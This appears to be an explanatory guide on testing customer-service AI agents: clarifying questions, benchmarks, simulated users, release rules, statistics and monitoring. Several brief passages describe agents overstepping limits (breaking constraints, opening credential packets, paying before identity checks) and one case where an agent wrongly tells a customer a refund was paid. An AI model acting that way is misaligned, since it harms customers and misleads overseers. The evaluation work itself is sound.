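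When the request left out a constraint, agents completed the task as often as with the full request, but every completed run broke a constraint. A team that tracked only completion would see nothing wrong. For the two GPT-5.6 models, completion rose by about six points without the constraint. If the refund team judged its agent by completed refunds, deleting the zip code rule from the policy would probably look like an improvement, since the agent would no longer turn away customers who couldn't give the right code. Someone has to check separately whether the agent was allowed to do the work it completed.

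However, the 0% doesn't show that agents ignore rules. In the scheduling task, the full request forbids the agent to open "validation packets", and the tool's description warns that they contain protected credentials. The version with a missing constraint drops both warnings and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opened the packet was following its instructions. Because the rule is hidden, this version is an unfair test of obedience and works better as a test of what happens when a company forgets to write a rule down. The version with an ambiguous constraint comes closer to testing judgement. In the scheduling task, it still forbids clearly secret material but describes the forbidden tools as useful for the final submission. Across all tasks, agents complied with ambiguous constraints in fewer than half of runs.

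Unclear requests also make agents look less consistent across the three repetitions. With the full request, 18% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded in only one or two of the three runs, compared with 29% when the goal was ambiguous. The ranking of the models changed too. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on full requests but the lowest on average when something was unclear, so a team that compares models only on well-written requests may choose the wrong one for its customers.

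### Asking too much and too little

Nobody answered the agents' questions in that experiment. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking the user questions and tested whether the agents used it well. To do this, the researchers first needed a reliable way to make clear tasks unclear. Their method has three steps.

1. A language model splits the request into pieces of information and rates how critical and how guessable each one is. The priority of a piece is `criticality × (1 − guessability)`, so a vital detail that nobody could guess comes first.
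2. The model deletes one or two pieces. It can also replace them with vague wording such as "the file", though the published benchmark uses deletion.
3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times. If they always fail, the gap is *outcome-critical*. If they succeed in some runs and end in different states, it is *divergent*. If they always succeed, it is *benign*.

The last step also catches requests that have become different but clear tasks. Shortening "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" to "Find me all users" would make every agent fail the original test, even though the shortened request needs no clarification.

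The researchers made 285 shortened tasks from three benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of MCP tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 original tasks at least once in three runs. It solved 47 of the shortened ones, and 78 when it could ask a simulated user questions. The size of these drops depends partly on how many outcome-critical tasks the researchers chose to include, so the figures don't show how much performance would drop when real customers make vague requests.

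Models differed greatly in how often they asked.

| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | Gain from asking | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32 points | 81% | 22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32 points | 11% | 0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21 points | 0% | −1 point |

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as Sonnet 4.5 for the same gain, so many of its questions were unnecessary. On the coding tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 benefited from its tendency to ask, while Gemini gained nothing by not asking. A model may therefore ask too many questions for one kind of task but the right number for another.

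A sentence in the prompt can change how often an agent asks questions. When the prompt described the user as very busy, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions in 300 runs and gained 16.7 points on a partial-credit score. With no description of the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the prompt said the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points, which is only 2.3 more points for 80 more questions.

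Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague wording can do more damage than deleting information, because an agent that reads "the file" may confidently pick one, while an obvious omission prompts it to ask. In the *AM-Bench* experiment, success was instead lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, but noticing an omission doesn't help an agent if nobody answers its question. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's results on the full request. Success was then higher for missing goals (36.6%) than for ambiguous ones (31.6%).

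### Which questions help

Some missing facts matter more than others, and users can't supply all of them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both problems with bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. They removed different kinds of information from the reports, had a coding agent attempt 700 of the shortened versions, and estimated how strongly each kind was associated with success. Information about the error itself, such as the message or where the program crashed, had the strongest association, followed by details of how to implement the fix. The margins of error overlap, so this order is uncertain.

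They also compared questions that were answerable from the original report with questions that weren't. People can usually share an error message or say which version of Python they have, but they are much less likely to know the order in which a program's internal components run.

The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters that writes questions before a separate coding agent starts work. Training rewarded questions that the report didn't already answer, that were specific to the problem, that the user could answer, and that asked for the most useful kinds of information. A simulated user answered the questions using the full report.

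| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No questions, full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI solved only three more of the 250 tasks than GPT-5, so the two are effectively tied, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. CLARITI recovered three quarters of the 19 points lost to the missing information. About 26% of its questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Only 37% of each model's questions asked for information that was in the full report but missing from the shortened one, so both have plenty of room to improve.

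When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm performance by cluttering the agent's input. This is doubtful, because GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable, yet its success rate was five percentage points higher.

### Scoring the decision to ask

The refund team's rubric already requires the agent to ask a question when a request has several possible readings and the agent can't use its tools to determine which is right. For example, "Please refund the kettle" needs no question if `find_order` shows only one kettle. Each run falls into one of four cases, depending on whether a question was required and whether the agent asked one.

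| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Question necessary | Correct. The customer spends a moment answering. | Missed question. The agent may refund the wrong item, or guess correctly by luck. |
| Question unnecessary | Needless question. The customer waits and may give up. | Correct. The agent gets on with the refund. |

An outcome check alone would pass the lucky guess. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) also criticize ordinary benchmarks for giving the same score to an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement and one that asks about it. The refund team should therefore record questions the agent should have asked but didn't, even in runs that ended well.

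Failing to ask a necessary question and asking a needless one rarely cost the same. In an invented test, 40 requests need a clarifying question and 160 don't. One version of the agent misses ten necessary questions and asks eight needless ones. Another misses four and asks 48 needless ones. If a missed question costs the shop $20 on average and a needless one costs 50 cents, the first version's errors cost $204 and the second's cost $104. The second version is the better choice, even though it makes nearly three times as many errors.

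The agent also has to ask the right thing. "Can you tell me more?" counts as asking but may not reveal which kettle broke. Trinh and colleagues hide three to five facts in each task and score questions by *precision*, the share of questions that target a hidden fact, and *recall*, the share of hidden facts that the agent's questions uncover. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

`Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

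An agent that uncovers four of five hidden facts with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. An agent therefore can't get a high score by asking about everything. But the formula gives missed facts and needless questions equal weight, and recall is undefined for a request with nothing missing, so a shop whose requests are mostly clear needs a separate count of needless questions.

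On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Ask-F1 of the four models tested, at 57.5%. It solved 90.7% of the tasks at least once in three runs when it had all the facts, and 39.3% when it had to ask for them. The drop is steep partly because the researchers kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever solve without the hidden facts.

### Comparing full and reduced requests

A team can use a paired comparison to measure how much an unclear request worsens an agent's results. The team gives the same agent a full request and a reduced one, then judges both results by the full request. The average difference between the two scores measures the effect of the missing information. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* with three agents that search for sources and write long research reports.

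To decide what to remove, they studied how three junior researchers had reworded their own questions after an unsatisfactory answer. The researchers had most often left out the scope, such as a time period or place, followed by exact technical terms and preferences about the answer. Removing the scope or the terms from benchmark questions clearly lowered most agents' scores, while removing preferences usually had a small effect.

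The citations in the reports still supported the claims as well as before. The agents were writing well-sourced answers to questions the user hadn't quite asked, so the reports would have passed a check of the citations alone.

For the refund agent, a third condition would show whether asking helps. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of runs with full requests, 35% with reduced requests and a customer who never answers, and 80% with reduced requests and a customer who answers. Removing information lowers the success rate by 55 points, and the agent's questions recover 45 of them. If the third rate were 40% instead of 80%, the agent would probably be asking too rarely or asking for the wrong facts, and the transcripts would show which.

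### Simulated customers who know too much

In the third condition, another language model usually answers the agent's questions. Pu and colleagues' model answers only questions about the deleted information and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. In Trinh and colleagues' test, the answering tool returns "irrelevant question" unless the agent asks about one of the hidden facts. These rules stop the simulated user from revealing everything, but it still has every answer, whereas a real customer may have lost the order number or not know which model of kettle they bought.

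Simulated users without such rules tend to volunteer too much. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer on the 165 tasks of *τ-bench*. A simulated customer often begins with a full name, email address and order number, where a person might only write that they need help with a return. People sent short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Telling one model to behave more like the people made some of its habits more realistic and others less so, and lowered its overall similarity score.

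Simulated customers can make an agent look worse than it is with people, as well as better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in four countries for 18 *τ-bench* retail tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. Some of this gap could be chance, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still be able to solve it. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), a difference that a test with one simulated customer would have missed.

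Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. For the refund team, a few dozen conversations with real people would at least show whether customers understand the agent's questions and can answer them.

### Choosing a repair

When a request is unclear, the agent should first check what it can find out with its tools. Looking things up also reveals gaps that aren't apparent from the message. For example, the agent learns that order 5208 contains two kettles only by opening the order. When Trinh and colleagues took away Opus 4.6's tools for inspecting the database, the share of hidden facts it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent told to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss many of the important ones.

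**Asking** works best before the agent has committed to an approach. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a fact from agents and supplied it at different points in the run. The MCP-Atlas results below are the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs.

| When the agent gets the fact | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
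| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The samples are small, but the difference for goals is large. An agent that learns the goal late has already done the wrong work, but an agent missing an input can sometimes find it by itself. In a separate test where agents decided when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. For the refund agent, the natural time to ask is after `find_order` and before `issue_refund`.

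**Stating an assumption** saves the customer from having to answer a question. It suits a report, which the reader can correct and request again, but "I assumed you meant the $40 kettle" is little help after the agent has bought it. Wen and colleagues found that research agents that stated an assumption usually lost more quality than agents that hadn't noticed anything missing. This shows that stating an assumption doesn't make it correct, but it doesn't prove that the statement did harm, because agents may notice mainly the worst gaps in a request.

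**A reversible action** lowers the cost of a wrong guess. The agent should ask when

`chance of a wrong guess × cost of acting on it > cost of asking`

Suppose the invented agent guesses the wrong kettle 30% of the time, a wrong refund costs the shop $15, and asking the customer which one they mean costs 50 cents. Guessing costs $4.50 on average, so the agent should ask. If the shop adds a tool that prepares a refund and lets the customer correct it with one click before any money moves, a wrong guess may cost only 50 cents. Guessing then costs 15 cents on average, so the agent can go ahead without asking. The team should measure the 30% from its own runs, since a model's estimate of its own accuracy may be wrong.

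**Changing the input form** prevents the gap. A page that lists the customer's recent orders, with a checkbox beside each item and a choice between refund and replacement, would clear up what the customer wants in three of the four invented messages before the agent starts. But every customer then has to fill in the form, including those whose message would have been clear, and some will still pick the wrong item.

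None of these repairs works well for a missing constraint. An agent rarely asks about a rule it doesn't know exists, and Huang and colleagues estimated that answering all their agents' questions would have raised success by about 15 points for unclear goals but only three for unclear constraints. If the constraint comes from the customer, as with the cancelled card, the form can include a field for where to send the money. If it comes from the shop, it is safest in the tool's code. An `issue_refund` tool that blocks payment without the correct zip code enforces the rule even when the policy page no longer includes it.

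## Deciding to release and watching the agent in use

After repairing a tool or adding an input form, the refund team must decide whether to release the new version of its agent to customers. The average success rate is a poor guide on its own, because a version can improve on hard requests while getting worse at routine ones or making a rare, expensive mistake. A better rule combines two suites of tasks with limits on severe errors, cost and delay. The team should write the rule down before it has the results, so that they don't influence the rule.

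### Progress suites and regression suites

Anthropic recommends separating tasks that the agent still struggles with from tasks it already handles. The hard tasks form a *progress suite* (Anthropic's term is "capability evals"), which should start with a low success rate to leave room for improvement. The solved tasks form a *regression suite*, where the success rate should be close to 100% and a drop is a sign that a change has broken something. Once the agent reliably solves a progress task, the team moves it to the regression suite.

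Even an agent that succeeds in nearly every run can fail a regression test by chance. Suppose the regression suite has 30 tasks and the agent succeeds in 98% of runs of each one. If the team runs each task once, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. A rule that forbids any failure would therefore block an unchanged agent almost half the time. It is better to rerun a failed task, perhaps ten times with each version, and compare the results.

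According to Anthropic's January 2026 account, Descript keeps two test suites for its video-editing agent, one to measure quality and one to catch regressions. The tests cover whether the agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. People graded the runs at first. Models now grade them using the product team's criteria, and people periodically check the models' grading.

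Bolt already had a widely used agent when it started building tests. In three months it built a system that inspects the agent's code automatically, has other agents try out the resulting apps in a browser, and uses model judges for qualities such as following instructions. For Claude Code, Anthropic started with feedback from staff and users, then added tests for narrow qualities such as concision, and later for harder ones such as over-engineering. These accounts show that a team can start late and still build a useful suite, but Anthropic gives no before-and-after figures, so it is unclear how many bad releases the suites prevented.

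### Limits that an average can't offset

Some errors are bad enough that no improvement elsewhere makes up for them. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score for agents as

`safety = 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of violations`

with a severity of 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent that pays a stranger in one run out of 100 and otherwise behaves perfectly scores 0.99, which looks excellent. For this reason they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a separate, hard constraint. In their tests on *τ-bench*, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall.

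For the refund agent, the severe errors might be the three its coded check already looks for: paying before getting the zip code, refunding the wrong order, and paying too much.

Limits on cost and delay are simpler, but the team should look at the slowest runs as well as the average. An agent that usually takes 20 seconds and occasionally takes ten minutes may have an acceptable average, but customers who wait ten minutes will probably leave.

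### An invented release

In an invented example, the refund team rewrites the instructions so that the agent tries harder to resolve unusual requests, such as refunds on gift cards. The team runs the old and new versions 15 times on each of 50 tasks, for a total of 750 runs per version. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every task in a suite has the same success rate.

| Measure | Rule for release | Old version | New version |
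|---|---|---|---|
| Progress suite (20 tasks) | Must rise | 20% | 55% |
| Regression suite (30 tasks) | No decline beyond chance | 98% | 88% |
| Average success, all 50 tasks | None | 67% | 75% |
| pass^3, all 50 tasks | No decline beyond chance | 57% | 48% |
| Runs with a severe error | None allowed | 0 | 2 |
| Average cost per run | At most 15 cents | 11 cents | 8 cents |
| Time in which 95% of runs finish | At most 90 seconds | 70 seconds | 55 seconds |

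The new version is faster, cheaper and eight points better on average, but pass^3, the probability that three runs of a task all succeed, has fallen by nine points. The drop comes from the regression tasks, where the agent used to pass three runs in a row 94% of the time (0.98³) and now does so 68% of the time (0.88³).

The rise in the average is also misleading because hard tasks make up 40% of the suite. If they make up only 10% of what customers ask for, the expected success rate with customers falls:

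`old version: 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 20% = 90.2%`

`new version: 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 55% = 84.7%`

In the two runs with a severe error, the new version of the agent paid before asking for the zip code. This doesn't prove that the new version makes the error more often than the old one. If both versions made it equally often, there would still be a one in four chance that both errors came from the new version. But the limit on severe errors applies regardless of how often the old version makes them. The runs show that the agent can pay someone whose identity it hasn't checked, and the old version may do the same.

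The team should therefore keep the old version in service and change `issue_refund` to pay only when given the correct zip code, which protects customers whichever version is running. That fix alone wouldn't justify releasing the new version, which would still fail the routine tasks too often. The team would read the failed regression runs, revise the instructions and repeat the whole test.

In the meantime, the shop can send only gift-card orders to the new version, provided it can recognise them before the agent starts and the tool's code already blocks unverified payments. Or the agent can prepare refunds for staff to approve. Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be should depend on how independently it acts, since an agent that fails unpredictably in one task out of ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting on its own.

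### What 300 clean runs can prove

The old version made no severe error in 750 runs, and it is tempting to conclude that it never makes one. A zero does set an upper limit on the error rate. To find it with 95% confidence, the team can take the formula for how many transcripts to read and solve it for the failure rate p instead of the number of runs n:

`(1 − p)^n = 0.05`

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

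If an agent has no failures in 300 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate, p, is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, 300 runs with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The approximation p ≈ 3/n, where n is the number of runs, is known as the *rule of three*.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
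| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The limit applies to customers' requests only if the runs are a random sample of those requests. The 750 test runs aren't, because they repeat the same 50 tasks. The limit also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If a model judge catches only 40% of bad runs, the limit after 300 unflagged runs is about 2.5% instead of 1%.

Even if a sample of 300 contains no errors, the team learns little about rarer events. Suppose the agent sends a large refund to the wrong person once in 10,000 requests. A sample of 300 would miss this fault 97% of the time, but at a shop with 10,000 requests a month, the agent would make the mistake about once a month. To show by random sampling that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 runs without the mistake, all correctly judged.

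Testing the dangerous situation directly takes fewer tests. If 1% of customers give a wrong zip code, a random sample of 300 requests contains about three with wrong zip codes. If the team tests 300 different requests that all have wrong zip codes and the agent never pays, the failure rate in that situation is below about 1%. The rate of this failure across all requests is then below about 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. This works only for dangers the team has thought of, and only if the test requests resemble the real ones.

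### Four ways to watch a live agent

Testing can't rule out rare or unforeseen failures, so the team has to keep watching the agent after release. Anthropic compares several methods for this, which differ in what they can detect, how soon they can detect it and how their results are biased.

| Method | What it detects | How late | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Crashes, delays, rising costs, broken rules that code can recognise | Soon after customers encounter the problem | There is no answer key, so a wrong refund can look normal |
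| A/B test | Changes in what customers do | Days or weeks | It covers only changes the team puts into use, and rarely shows the cause |
| User ratings and reports | Problems nobody expected, with real examples | When a customer notices and bothers to report it | Few people respond, and mostly about severe problems |
| Expert review | Subtle faults in judgement or explanation | As long as it takes to read the runs | Samples are small and experts disagree |

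The skipped zip code shows why one method isn't enough. A customer who gets a refund without an identity check has no reason to complain, so ratings won't reveal the fault. A monitoring program can find it in the tool calls within minutes. A customer whose refund is on hold may even rate the agent highly, because the agent said the money had been paid.

An *A/B test* assigns customers at random to the old or new version and compares the results. It can take a long time. Suppose 10% of the invented shop's customers write again about the same order within a week, and the team hopes to reduce this to 8%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection, each version needs

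`7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 customers`

At 400 requests a day, split evenly between the two groups, that takes 16 days, plus a week to see whether the last customers write again. An agent that refunded everyone would probably win an A/B test on customer satisfaction, so the severe-error checks have to run on both groups throughout.

Ratings can greatly exaggerate a failure rate. Suppose 50 of a shop's 1,000 customers get bad service, and 20% of those 50 leave a rating, compared with 2% of the other 950. The shop receives ten bad ratings and 19 good ones, which suggests a failure rate of 34% when the true rate is 5%. A sudden rise in bad ratings is still worth investigating, as Anthropic learned in 2025.

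### The faults behind Claude's worse answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computing systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although nobody had intended to change the models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains the company's findings.

From 5 August, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed traffic made this misrouting far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the system misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the same people kept getting worse answers.

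A separate configuration error on 25 August occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The remaining fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It sometimes removed the most probable next token from the model's choices. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault was hard to reproduce because it could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

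Anthropic's tests didn't show the decline users were reporting. According to McAllister, the tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a stray character may see the error message, correct the line and pass the task. A test that checks only the outcome would count this as a success, though the agent might take more steps.

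The early fault may also have been too small for tests to detect. If 0.8% of test runs had gone to the wrong servers and every one had failed, the score would have dropped by less than a percentage point, which is within the ordinary variation between runs on a suite of 500 tasks. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change.

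Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, says detailed user reports helped isolate the faults. The company then developed tests that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, began checking for unexpected characters before each deployment, and replaced the faulty token-selection method with a slightly slower exact one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where the tests could catch a routing error.

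Some engineers considered this response incomplete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who objected to the apparent lack of unit tests and to Anthropic's reliance on more evaluations. A small test of the token-selection code would take less computing than running a whole agent and would point directly to the cause. It might not have caught this fault, whose behaviour depended on the operations around it, but a team can use both kinds of test.

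As the episode shows, an agent that runs on a rented model can get worse even when its team has changed nothing. The refund team could run a few dozen regression tasks through the live service every day. That would detect a fault affecting every request, but probably not one affecting 0.8% of them.

### Later cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex, that autumn. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes a growing number of public complaints around the launch of a new model, while the company's own use of Codex and its main product statistics did not immediately show a problem. OpenAI assigned engineers to investigate full time. Early on, they improved the feedback command so that users could mark a result as good, bad or a bug and describe what had happened.

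In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model. All three had passed internal testing.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some requests took so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests could not measure how much quality users would give up for speed, but an A/B test or a small trial might have shown this earlier.

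On 26 March, Anthropic's engineers tried to save computation by deleting the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent had no record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool calls. Code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's staff had all missed the bug, which appeared only in resumed sessions. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce inside the company. The refund team's tests could easily miss a similar bug, because a scripted customer replies at once, while a real one may spend an hour looking for the order number.

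On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of tests had shown no decline. Engineers later removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With many lines and many tests, one such drop could be chance, but that is less likely when it appears with two models. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

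Users had also collected their own evidence. In an audit described by InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the measure is easy to copy because a program can count how often an agent reads before it acts without knowing whether any result was right.

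Anthropic has since promised to run a broad suite for each model whenever the instructions change, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It also promised to add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. A gradual release limits the harm from a bad version but slows the collection of evidence. If the refund team starts with 5% of 400 daily requests, it gets 20 runs a day and needs 15 days to collect 300.

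### Keeping the tests up to date

A progress suite eventually becomes too easy. Anthropic notes that leading models went from about 30% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified within a year. It adds that when few unsolved tasks remain, large improvements produce only small gains in score. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt and didn't measure the model's progress on longer jobs, so the company built a new set of agent tests. The refund team would add harder requests once the agent solves most of its progress tasks.

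The team should run a solved task often enough to trust the result before moving it to the regression suite. By the rule of three, 30 successes in a row put the failure rate below about 10%, while ten in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

Test tasks can become wrong when the shop changes its policies. If the refund deadline moves from 30 days to 60, the agent should refund a lamp that arrived 40 days ago, but a task that still has refusal as the correct answer will count the refund as an error. Recorded tool results also go out of date. If the payment system renames a field and the tests keep replaying old responses, the agent can pass every test even though it fails for every customer. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because databases, tools and data formats change.

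The researchers also tested such changes deliberately. Most models handled failing tools and altered data formats well, but many did worse when they merely reworded the request. The refund team should therefore write several versions of each customer message and add new ones from live conversations.

A new model requires a full run of both suites and the severe-error checks, and the instructions may need revision too. Anthropic writes that teams with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while others need weeks. To keep this work from lapsing, Anthropic has a dedicated team maintain the testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks.

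Live failures are the best source of new tasks. When a customer reports a wrong refund, the team can recreate the order with invented personal details, confirm that the current agent fails the task at least sometimes, and add it to the progress suite. Once the agent is fixed, the team moves the task to the regression suite to catch the fault if it returns. Over the years, both suites fill with requests that once caused trouble, so their average becomes a poorer measure of how often ordinary customers are well served. To estimate that, the team still has to have people judge a random sample of recent conversations.
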